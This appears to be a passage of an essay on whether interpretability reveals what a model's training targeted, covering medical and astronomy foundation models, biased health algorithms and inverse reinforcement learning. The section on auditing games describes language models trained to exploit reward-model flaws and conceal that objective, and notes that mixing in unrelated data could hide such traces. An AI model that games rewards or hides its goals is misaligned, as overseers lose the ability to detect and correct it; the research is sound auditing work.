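The Oxford patients and controls were well matched for age and sex. Goodfire also replaced each measurement with its rank among the regions of the same person's genome, which removes any change that affects all regions equally. Ranking may not remove a change in the mix of cells that the DNA came from.

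The ranking also makes it harder to compare the result with other studies. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* reports no significant difference in median fragment size between 35 patients (167 base pairs) and 35 controls (165). An earlier exploratory study, which Liu, Li and colleagues describe, found that patients had less DNA in fragments of about 166 and 500 base pairs, so the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's was not completely new. But both studies looked at fragments overall, whereas Goodfire's classifier depends on which regions have relatively short fragments, so neither confirms or contradicts Goodfire's result.

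*Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* provides better support for the general idea. It reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 ageing people, but it used its own measures of fragmentation and did not test Goodfire's eleven features. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026) studied 1,576 people and found changes in fragment patterns across many illnesses, including vascular and autoimmune disease. An unusual pattern in an older person could therefore have many causes. However, their classifier for liver disease rarely responded to other diseases, which suggests that some patterns are specific to particular diseases. The two studies are probably not independent, because both describe one patient group of 570 or 571 people and another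 of 231.

Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of the eleven features on more people. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK, which could provide the data for such a test. GEN also reports an 89% success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but that figure is for Pleiades, not the simple classifier.

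Goodfire reasonably describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning that the model helped the researchers decide what to test. But they may not have needed a model with 7 billion weights for this, because cancer researchers already used fragment length and anyone with the samples could have run the same logistic regression. Davis made a similar complaint about the knot theorem.

### Testing 604,185 pairs

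Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, used sparse autoencoders on data from a much larger group of 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. For each scan, one foundation model processed the images, another the radiologist's report, and a third the patient's recent laboratory results. The researchers trained one autoencoder on each model's output, using data from patients at Stanford's main hospital, and obtained 4,285 features.

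The researchers used a language model to name the features. For each feature, they gave the model data from 20 patients in whom it was strongly active and 20 in whom it was inactive. The model then wrote one sentence about what distinguished the two groups, such as cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) with swollen veins. To check each description, the researchers had the model use it to sort a shuffled set of new patients.

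They then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses that first appeared in a patient's record one to four years after the scan. They had chosen these diagnoses because the foundation models' outputs predicted them well, which made associations easier to find. They measured each association by its odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a diagnosis rise when the feature increases by one standard deviation.

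Testing every feature against every diagnosis meant $4{,}285 \times 141 = 604{,}185$ tests. The usual threshold for significance, 0.05, lets through one in twenty useless associations, so about 30,000 pairs would pass even if no feature had anything to do with any disease. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{604{,}185} \approx 8.28 \times 10^{-8}.$$

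With this threshold, the chance of even one false positive in the whole search is at most 5%, provided the individual tests are valid. In total, 4,463 associations with higher risk passed it, involving 397 features.

The tests wrongly treated every scan as independent, even though the 20,391 scans in this first group came from 14,652 patients. That overstates the evidence, but probably not by enough to matter much when the threshold is so strict. It matters more for the later check at the Mayo Clinic, which had more than two scans per patient and a looser threshold.

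Holland and colleagues tested the 4,463 associations in three new groups without retraining anything, using a threshold that allows about 5% of the associations that pass to be false.

| New patients | Number | Associations retested | Replicated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford's main hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Mayo Clinic, four hospitals | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

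(The Mayo test left out the laboratory features because fewer than a third of patients there had laboratory results.)

More associations replicated at the community hospital than among new patients at the original one, most likely because the community hospital supplied data on nearly five times as many people. Some of the failures elsewhere are therefore probably due to a lack of data. Others may be due to differences in record-keeping. A feature for metastatic cancer had 32 associations, of which 25 replicated at Stanford, 26 at the community hospital and none at the Mayo Clinic. The researchers suspect that the hospitals assign diagnosis codes differently, since advanced cancer almost certainly has consequences for patients at the Mayo Clinic too.

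This is far stronger evidence than a test on 25 people, but the Bonferroni correction and the replications mainly protect against chance findings. A confounder present in every hospital will produce an association that replicates in all of them.

### Separating a disease from its company

Holland and colleagues give the example of ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Cirrhosis can cause ascites and also raises the risk of liver cancer, so ascites will predict liver cancer even if it does not contribute to the cancer.

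| Later liver cancer | With fluid | Without fluid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with cirrhosis | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Patients without cirrhosis | 5 of 500 (1%) | 95 of 9,500 (1%) |
| All patients | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 145 of 10,000 (1.45%) |

Overall, patients with fluid are nearly four times as likely to develop liver cancer, but the fluid makes no difference among patients with the same liver condition.

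To adjust for many confounders at once, the researchers fitted the model

$$\log \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \theta T + r(W),$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the patient later receives the diagnosis, $T$ is the feature's activation and $W$ is the set of confounders. The function $r$ can take almost any shape, and the researchers estimated it by machine learning. The number $\theta$ measures what remains of the association once $r(W)$ has accounted for the confounders, and $e^\theta$ is the adjusted odds ratio. For each association, $W$ included age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use, along with up to ten other features that predicted the same diagnosis. This is an advantage of splitting a model's activations into separate features, because each feature can serve as a control for the others.

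Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) survived in the original group, and 643 of 3,109 (20.7%) survived at the Mayo Clinic. The pattern of losses makes medical sense. Of the ascites feature's 68 associations, 14 survived, including only one of its ten with liver disease. Six of the cirrhosis feature's nine associations with liver disease survived.

The result depends on what goes into $W$. A researcher testing ascites should not adjust for another feature that measures the fluid, or for a consequence of the fluid, because either adjustment could hide a real effect. Holland and colleagues therefore excluded any feature whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or more. They chose this cutoff by inspecting examples and report that the results are sensitive to it.

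The feature for an enlarged spleen predicted liver cancer in all four patient groups, even after the automatic adjustment. But that adjustment left out liver disease, because its correlation with spleen size (0.46) was above the cutoff. When the researchers added cirrhosis and other liver findings by hand, the association weakened. A correlation can't show whether a second feature is a cause, a consequence or a copy of the first, so someone who understands the disease has to decide.

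### Better than published markers

A search that mostly rediscovers known risks could still be useful if it finds stronger markers. Holland and colleagues used an AI agent to screen 342,647 medical papers on 21 diagnoses and rebuilt 411 published markers from their own patient data. For each diagnosis, they used data from the original hospital to choose the ten best Glyph features and up to ten of the best published markers, then compared the two sets. In new patients from Stanford and the community hospital, 64.8% of the Glyph associations replicated, compared with 41.2% of the published ones. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for the Glyph features and 1.16 for the published markers.

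The comparison favours Glyph in a few ways. The top ten Glyph features were selected much more strictly, from hundreds of candidates, while each diagnosis had only about 20 published markers. Many published markers also come from studies of other kinds of patient, and the researchers had to approximate some of them. A third set of markers, ordinary diagnosis codes that matched the Glyph features, replicated 54.8% of the time, and the gap between that and 64.8% could be chance ($p = 0.062$).

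Adding ten Glyph features to a prediction that already used the published markers raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain was larger for sepsis (0.673 to 0.706) and essentially zero for Alzheimer's and for dementia in general.

One of the study's more promising findings concerns dementia. Image features for hardened arteries raised the odds of a later dementia diagnosis by a factor of 2.28, and by 1.41 after adjustment for risk factors a radiologist had chosen. For the matching features from written reports, the factor fell from 1.61 to 0.93, which is no association. The scans therefore seem to contain information about dementia risk that radiologists did not write down. However, the AUROC for dementia was 0.871 without the Glyph features and 0.870 with them, so an association can survive adjustment and still be of little use for prediction.

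### Findings that nobody can describe

The feature with the most associations, I87, predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses. The researchers could not explain it and call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern" in the images, meaning one somehow related to the liver and bile ducts. Of the 96 associations, 91 replicated at Stanford, 93 at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic, and 52 remained after adjustment. Patients with the pattern had often had their gallbladder removed, but neither that nor cirrhosis nor a liver transplant fully explained the added risk.

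Holland and colleagues suggest that the image model may have learned a sign of disease that medicine has not recognised. If so, it would be the closest thing in either study to the knowledge that Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero. But I87 predicts two thirds of the diagnoses on the list, so it could also reflect general frailty that the adjustment did not fully capture. Radiologists can't look for I87 until somebody can describe what it looks like, and until then measuring it requires both the image model and the autoencoder.

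The same problem has come up in astronomy. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model called AION-1 estimates a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates its distance. The model's estimates had an $R^2$ of 0.869 when it used brightness measurements alone and 0.931 when it also used images. The researchers wanted to know why the images helped.

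They first looked at how spread out a galaxy appears. Probes could read this best from one attention head in the model's first layer ($R^2$ of 0.767, against 0.643 for the next best head), but switching that head off hardly changed the redshift estimates. When the researchers replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the $R^2$ for redshift fell to 0.556, well below the score with no image, which shows that the model does use extent. It spreads the information over several heads, so removing one makes little difference.

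A different head provided most of the benefit from images, especially for dusty galaxies. With every other head in its layer switched off, the model kept nearly all of that benefit. But probes found only weak information about dust in the head's output, and none of the astronomical calculations the researchers tested explains what it does. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence than Goodfire that the model uses the part they identified, because they removed it and measured the effect. However, an unexplained attention head gives astronomers nothing to look for in the sky, whereas a laboratory can measure fragment length in a new blood sample. The study reports no new astrophysical finding.

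### From prediction to treatment

The two medical studies are strong in different places.

| What researchers need to show | Alzheimer's study | Glyph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model uses the feature | Supported by gradients | Indirect: together, the features keep most of the models' predictive power |
| The feature predicts without the model | Yes, with 11 measures of fragment length | Not shown directly, though some features resemble ordinary blood tests |
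| It predicts elsewhere | Weak evidence from 25 people | 55% to 74% of associations, depending on the group |
| It survives adjustment for confounders | Matched for age and sex only | 27% of associations in the original group |
| An intervention changes the outcome | Not tested | Not tested |

The missing intervention matters less for a diagnostic test than for a finding meant to suggest a treatment. A diagnostic test can rely on a consequence of a disease. A blood test for Alzheimer's can use the length of DNA fragments even though nobody would try to treat the disease by changing that length, and the useful experiment would be a trial of whether people who take the test end up better off than people who don't. Holland and colleagues warn that a risk score built from a foundation model's full output may identify patients at risk without showing how to reduce that risk, because the score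 can mix treatable causes with mere signs of illness.

Holland and colleagues' data also include an example of the opposite error, missing a real cause. High LDL cholesterol is an established cause of heart disease, yet the Glyph features for abnormal cholesterol were not major predictors of it. The researchers suggest that this may be because so many of the patients were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. If so, treatment hid the effect of cholesterol, much as aggressive treatment hid the danger of asthma in the pneumonia model's data.

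## The case that explanations can show what training targeted

Researchers discovered the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma because one of the models they were comparing happened to be readable. This was one of the earliest cases in which an explanation exposed a gap between a training objective and what people wanted from a system. The researchers knew the objective and could read the model. In a later case, involving a health-care algorithm, researchers knew the objective but did not look inside the model. In a 2025 experiment, auditors had to find an objective that a model's makers had trained it to hide.

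### An asthma rule from the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate system that learned human-readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that patients with asthma were usually admitted straight to intensive care, and that this aggressive treatment lowered their risk. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

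The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. If hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending pregnant women home. They therefore chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable.

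Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with a more flexible readable model:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, and $\beta_0$ sets the average risk. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one of 46 features, such as age or asthma, and the last sum covers ten pairs of features that matter in combination. The model had an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and the more opaque random forests (0.846).

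Anyone can read such a model one curve at a time. The age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50 and reaches +0.35 at age 86. About 10.9% of the patients died, so a patient whose other terms add up to zero has a predicted risk of about 8.5% if under 50 and 14.7% at 86. The asthma term has one value for patients with asthma and a higher one for everyone else, so having asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk.

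This was correct for the training objective. The objective rewarded accurate predictions of who died under the care that hospitals actually gave, but a doctor who is deciding whether to admit someone needs a different quantity:

$$P(\text{death} \mid x, \text{usual care}) \quad \text{versus} \quad P(\text{death} \mid x, \text{sent home}).$$

For patients with asthma, usual care often meant intensive care, so the two probabilities were far apart. A test on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem because, as Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, predicting these patterns improves the model's score on the test set. He considers it a good model for a health insurer that wants to know what will happen under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. A doctor can easily repair it by setting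 the asthma term to zero or redrawing it.

The asthma problem was already known by 2015, so the other patterns in the curves are better evidence for the value of explanations. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the network from the 1990s had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease as well, but nobody realised because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them. The curves also exposed quirks in the records. For example, an odd flat stretch in the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered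 it as zero.

However, the asthma term did not show why asthma lowered the predicted risk. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply the reason, and a reader without medical knowledge might have believed that asthma itself lowers the risk. Caruana and colleagues also warn that the curves reflect correlations, and that some would change if developers added or removed a feature and retrained the model. For example, if they removed asthma from the records, the wheezing term might capture part of its effect.

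The model's objective, predicting deaths, was known without the explanation. The explanation helped by showing where that objective conflicted with the intended goal, in a form that a doctor could recognise and correct.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The second case concerns a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to around 200 million people a year in the United States. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for this help if they scored above the 97th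 percentile, and asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues report that Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. They simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

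The cause was the training objective. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. It predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, for example, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to it. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that treatment a patient cannot get is, by definition, cheaper.

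Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
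| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, but the choice of objective nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the problem on data from 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with a given score fell by 84%.

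The researchers found all this by comparing the algorithm's scores with measures of health that were not used in training. They had its inputs, outputs and objective, but they did not examine how it computed the scores.

I doubt that inspecting the model would have added much. Its inputs included diagnoses, medications, procedures and past costs. An attribution method would probably have given high scores to serious diagnoses and heavy spending, as one would also expect for an algorithm that predicted need. The three new algorithms made highly correlated predictions, so their explanations might have looked alike. Race would not have appeared in any of them, because it was not an input.

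A more detailed explanation could have provided a clue if it had shown that, of two patients with the same diagnoses, the one with lower past spending got the lower score. A doctor might then have thought of patients who spend little because they cannot get to a clinic. But someone would still have had to check whether such patients were common and who they were, which the comparison with health records did directly.

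The case does support a broader version of the view that systems bear traces of their objectives. The scores matched later costs about equally well in both groups but consistently understated how ill Black patients were. An outsider who saw that pattern could reasonably have guessed that the algorithm was predicting cost. But to see the pattern, the outsider would have needed to consider cost and health as the two candidate targets and have data on both.

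### An objective that the model hides

An auditor may not know a chatbot's objective or have an obvious outcome to compare with its answers, and the chatbot may give misleading replies. Researchers at Anthropic created this situation in what they call an auditing game. One group plants an objective in a model, and auditors who do not know the objective try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the first game, in which four teams of people investigated a model that exploited flaws in reward models, the models whose scores serve as a chatbot's reward during training.

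Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the test model using Llama 3.3, whose weights are public. They followed the same three stages as the original but used somewhat different training methods.

1. The model learned from synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and penalise health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.
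2. The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that exploited these biases. They left five biases out of this stage to see whether the model would exploit them anyway.
3. They trained the model to conceal what it was doing. This fits the planted objective, because one of the biases in the documents is a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in training affect a chatbot's behaviour.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often, so it had learned more than a list of habits. There is less evidence that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. When the researchers described a completely new bias to the model, it was only slightly more likely to act on the bias if they attributed it to a reward model than to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. On the same test, the original model's gap had grown by 11 percentage points during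 training.

Before the third stage, an automated questioner could get the model to explain its objective. Afterwards, the model almost always concealed it, even when the researchers had told the questioner what it was. The researchers also tried having the model write the user's side of a conversation, and having it complete a passage about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely. With the original model, these indirect methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively, but with the replica they essentially never did.

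Four teams are too few to show which tools make an audit succeed, and people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could repeat the audit many times from the same starting point. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, training-data and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If attempts were independent, four would be enough for about a 43% chance of at least one correct answer, so either the agents tended to fail in the same ways or pooling often missed the right answer.

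Interpretability tools and a search that finds training documents by meaning were both key to winning. This is good evidence that looking inside the model helped. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, and Anthropic cautions that planted behaviours may not resemble those of real models. One game is also not enough to rank the tools. Later benchmarks such as *AuditBench* (2026) evaluate auditing techniques on other models with hidden behaviours.

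In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the ordinary Llama model, before anyone planted an objective in it. They added up each feature's activity on the marker that opens the chatbot's turn, over many prompts, and inspected the 20 most active features. One of these became active when the model exploited a bias by giving a country's population in brackets, writing a number with needless decimals, recommending a film or telling the user to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases.

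Someone who only talked to the model might have noticed all these habits without connecting them. The feature suggests that they have a common source, which an auditor would want an explanation to show. But the researchers already knew the objective when they interpreted the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. In the ordinary Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning could easily have dismissed it. The researchers also did not report switching the feature off to see whether the habits disappeared, so it may accompany the habits without causing them.

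Searching the training data has an advantage in this game because the researchers planted the objective by writing documents about it. An auditor who searches for the right idea can find the objective described in plain English. The documents may also have made the objective easier to find with the autoencoder, by teaching the model to associate chocolate, decimals and voting with the single idea of a reward model's preferences. A chatbot that learned a similar goal by trial and error might have no such documents in its training data, and might not connect its habits through a single idea.

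### What training leaves behind

The general argument is that training builds up a model's weights through many small steps, each chosen to reduce the objective. A model therefore tends to develop representations of whatever helps with the objective, and little in training pushes it to represent anything else. For example, networks trained only to predict a legal move in Othello tended not to distinguish between boards that allowed the same moves. A trained model may conceal its objective in conversation, but this does not undo the changes that training made to its weights. If researchers have copies of the model from before and after training, they can look for those changes directly.

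Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 test models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned, each for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice on subjects such as medicine or investment, six had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had learned to love cats.

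The researchers ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left( h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}} \right),$$

where $h_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$. They then read $\bar\delta_j$ in two ways. They inserted it into a model's activations on a neutral prompt and recorded which words the model considered likely to come next. They also steered the tuned model by adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations while it answered everyday requests. For the model that loved cats, the likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a line about "cozy cat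 coffee".

To measure how informative these results were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second AI model graded its answers from 1 to 5. Agents without the activation differences could only talk to the models.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Found the broad purpose (grade 2 or higher) | Found specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
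| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The model with a preference for cats is an especially good example because its activations revealed something that a search of its training data would have missed. It was trained only on number sequences, and acquired the preference through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. An auditor who searched those data for cats would have found nothing, but the agent identified the preference from the activation differences alone.

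The 91% success rate is weaker support for the view than it appears, because a grade of 2 often required identifying only the subject of the training. A model trained to give reckless investment advice and one trained to give prudent advice would probably both show traces of "stocks" and "options". From the activation differences alone, the agent detected bad training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six models trained on harmful advice. Knowing the subject helps an auditor decide what to test, but it does not identify the objective.

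### Whether narrow training exaggerates the traces

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, which is the main objection to their own result. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by constantly representing "baking", even when its input is an unrelated web page. This would help less if the training data were more varied.

They tested the idea by removing the trace. With $P$ as the projection onto the direction of $\bar\delta$, they replaced the tuned model's activations with

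$$\tilde h = P\, h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\, h^{\text{tuned}},$$

which restores the original model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else alone. If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text. The researchers tried this on three models that had learned false facts. All three got worse on the fine-tuning data, and two got better on ordinary text. The third got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing other directions harmed it about as much, so its result says little either way.

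Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts. With equal amounts of both, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. The extra text sometimes made the models learn the false facts less well, especially one of the Llama models, which may explain part of the weakening. The other models mostly kept the false facts while their traces shrank. A developer who wanted to hide a narrow objective could therefore probably do so with little effort, at least from this method.

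The objection also affects how much we can learn from the auditing game. The first stage of training used documents that were all about the biases of reward models, and uniform data of this sort leaves strong traces. The documents may have unintentionally made the game easy.

Traces of narrow training remain visible in one fairly realistic situation. Developers usually turn a raw language model into a chatbot with broad training on many kinds of conversation. Minder and colleagues compared a raw model with a chatbot that had later received narrow training. The agent identified the narrow purpose about as well as before, even though the difference between the two models now included the effects of all the broad training too. The method might therefore help a company check whether someone had given its chatbot an extra round of narrow training.

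Training for a moderately specialised field left a weaker readable trace, and broad training on its own left little or none. Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces in their test models are artificially strong. Commercial chatbots learn from varied data with several objectives at once, so any signs of what their training targeted are likely to be fainter and spread over more of the model.

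## The case that the objective cannot be read off uniquely

Several objectives can fit the same evidence equally well. Better tools might pick up fainter traces of training, but they would not remove this more basic difficulty. Researchers have studied it most carefully in inverse reinforcement learning, where the evidence is behaviour.

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from the policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by letting it watch an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there is always a large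 set of them.

Their condition, as Amin and Singh (2016) restate it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state, $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ contains the corresponding probabilities if the agent takes action $a$ instead. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the expected total discounted reward from each state, so the condition means that no switch to another action would increase that total.

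A reward of zero everywhere always meets the condition, because the left side is then zero. The agent has nothing to gain or lose under this reward, so whatever it does is optimal. Amin and Singh note that no amount of further observation rules out the zero reward.

Leaving out the zero reward does not help much. Suppose an agent in a world with two states, A and B, can choose its next state at every step. It goes to B and stays there. The condition then reduces to $R(B) \ge R(A)$, which holds if the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, 1,000 in B and 999 in A, or negative in both and slightly lower in A. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives a single answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researcher, not the data.

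### Two rewards for the same behaviour

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy as it was. Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, and they don't want the extra rewards to change what the agent ends up doing. The paper proves that it is safe to add

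$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state}),$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, can assign any number to each state.

In the two-state world, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let reward 1 give 1 for every step that ends in B. If $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$, adding the shaping term to reward 1 produces reward 2.

| Step | Reward 1 | Shaping term | Reward 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
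| Move from A to B | 1 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

An agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ under reward 1. Under reward 2, it collects 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. If it moves back and forth forever, it gets about 5.26 under either reward, and if it never leaves A it gets nothing. The totals match because the shaping terms cancel from one step to the next:

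$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the potential of the starting state $s_0$ is left, and the agent can't change where it started. If the agent starts from B, every total is 10 lower under reward 2, so the ranking of policies is the same there too.

The two rewards still suggest quite different stories about the agent's motives. Under reward 1, the agent seems to like being in B. Under reward 2, it seems to want to arrive in B and to dread leaving, but to get nothing from being there. The agent's choices support both stories equally, and even a record of its training might not help to distinguish them. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. An agent that learned from reward 2 could therefore look the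 same as one that learned from reward 1 but started with its value estimates for B 10 points higher.

### When ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether an ambiguity is harmless. Suppose $f(R)$ is the evidence that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ is what somebody wants to work out from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity does no harm if

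$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

that is, if any two reward functions that produce the same evidence also give the same answer. They then calculated what each kind of evidence leaves open when there is an unlimited amount of it.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| A policy that is always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A policy with occasional mistakes, which are rarer when they cost more | Shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
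| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for steps that can never happen |

Mistakes are informative because their frequency shows how much the agent cares about the difference. The last row depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and real people are unlikely to match it.

Shifting reward between outcomes looks as harmless as shaping until the environment changes. Suppose that pulling a lever leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. One reward function pays 1 for either outcome, and another pays 2 for X and 0 for Y. The average is 1 in both cases, so an agent would choose the lever over a button that always pays 0.5. If an engineer then rebuilds the lever so that it always leads to Y, the agent with the first reward function should keep pulling it, and the agent with the second should switch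 to the button. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can go as wrong as one likes. Wherever the effects of an action have changed, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly can imply any average reward at all in the new one. (Their proof needs rewards that depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself.)

### A coin at the end of the level

Trained agents have the same problem when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training and to different behaviour later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, a coin-collecting agent in the platform game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level. The agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach the coin, which in training was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers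 put the coin in random places in tests, the agent generally ran past it.

The agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but the goal its makers intended did not. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to fix the failure. Adding more levels of the original kind helps much less. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels failed in the same way, because none of them separated the coin from the right-hand end.

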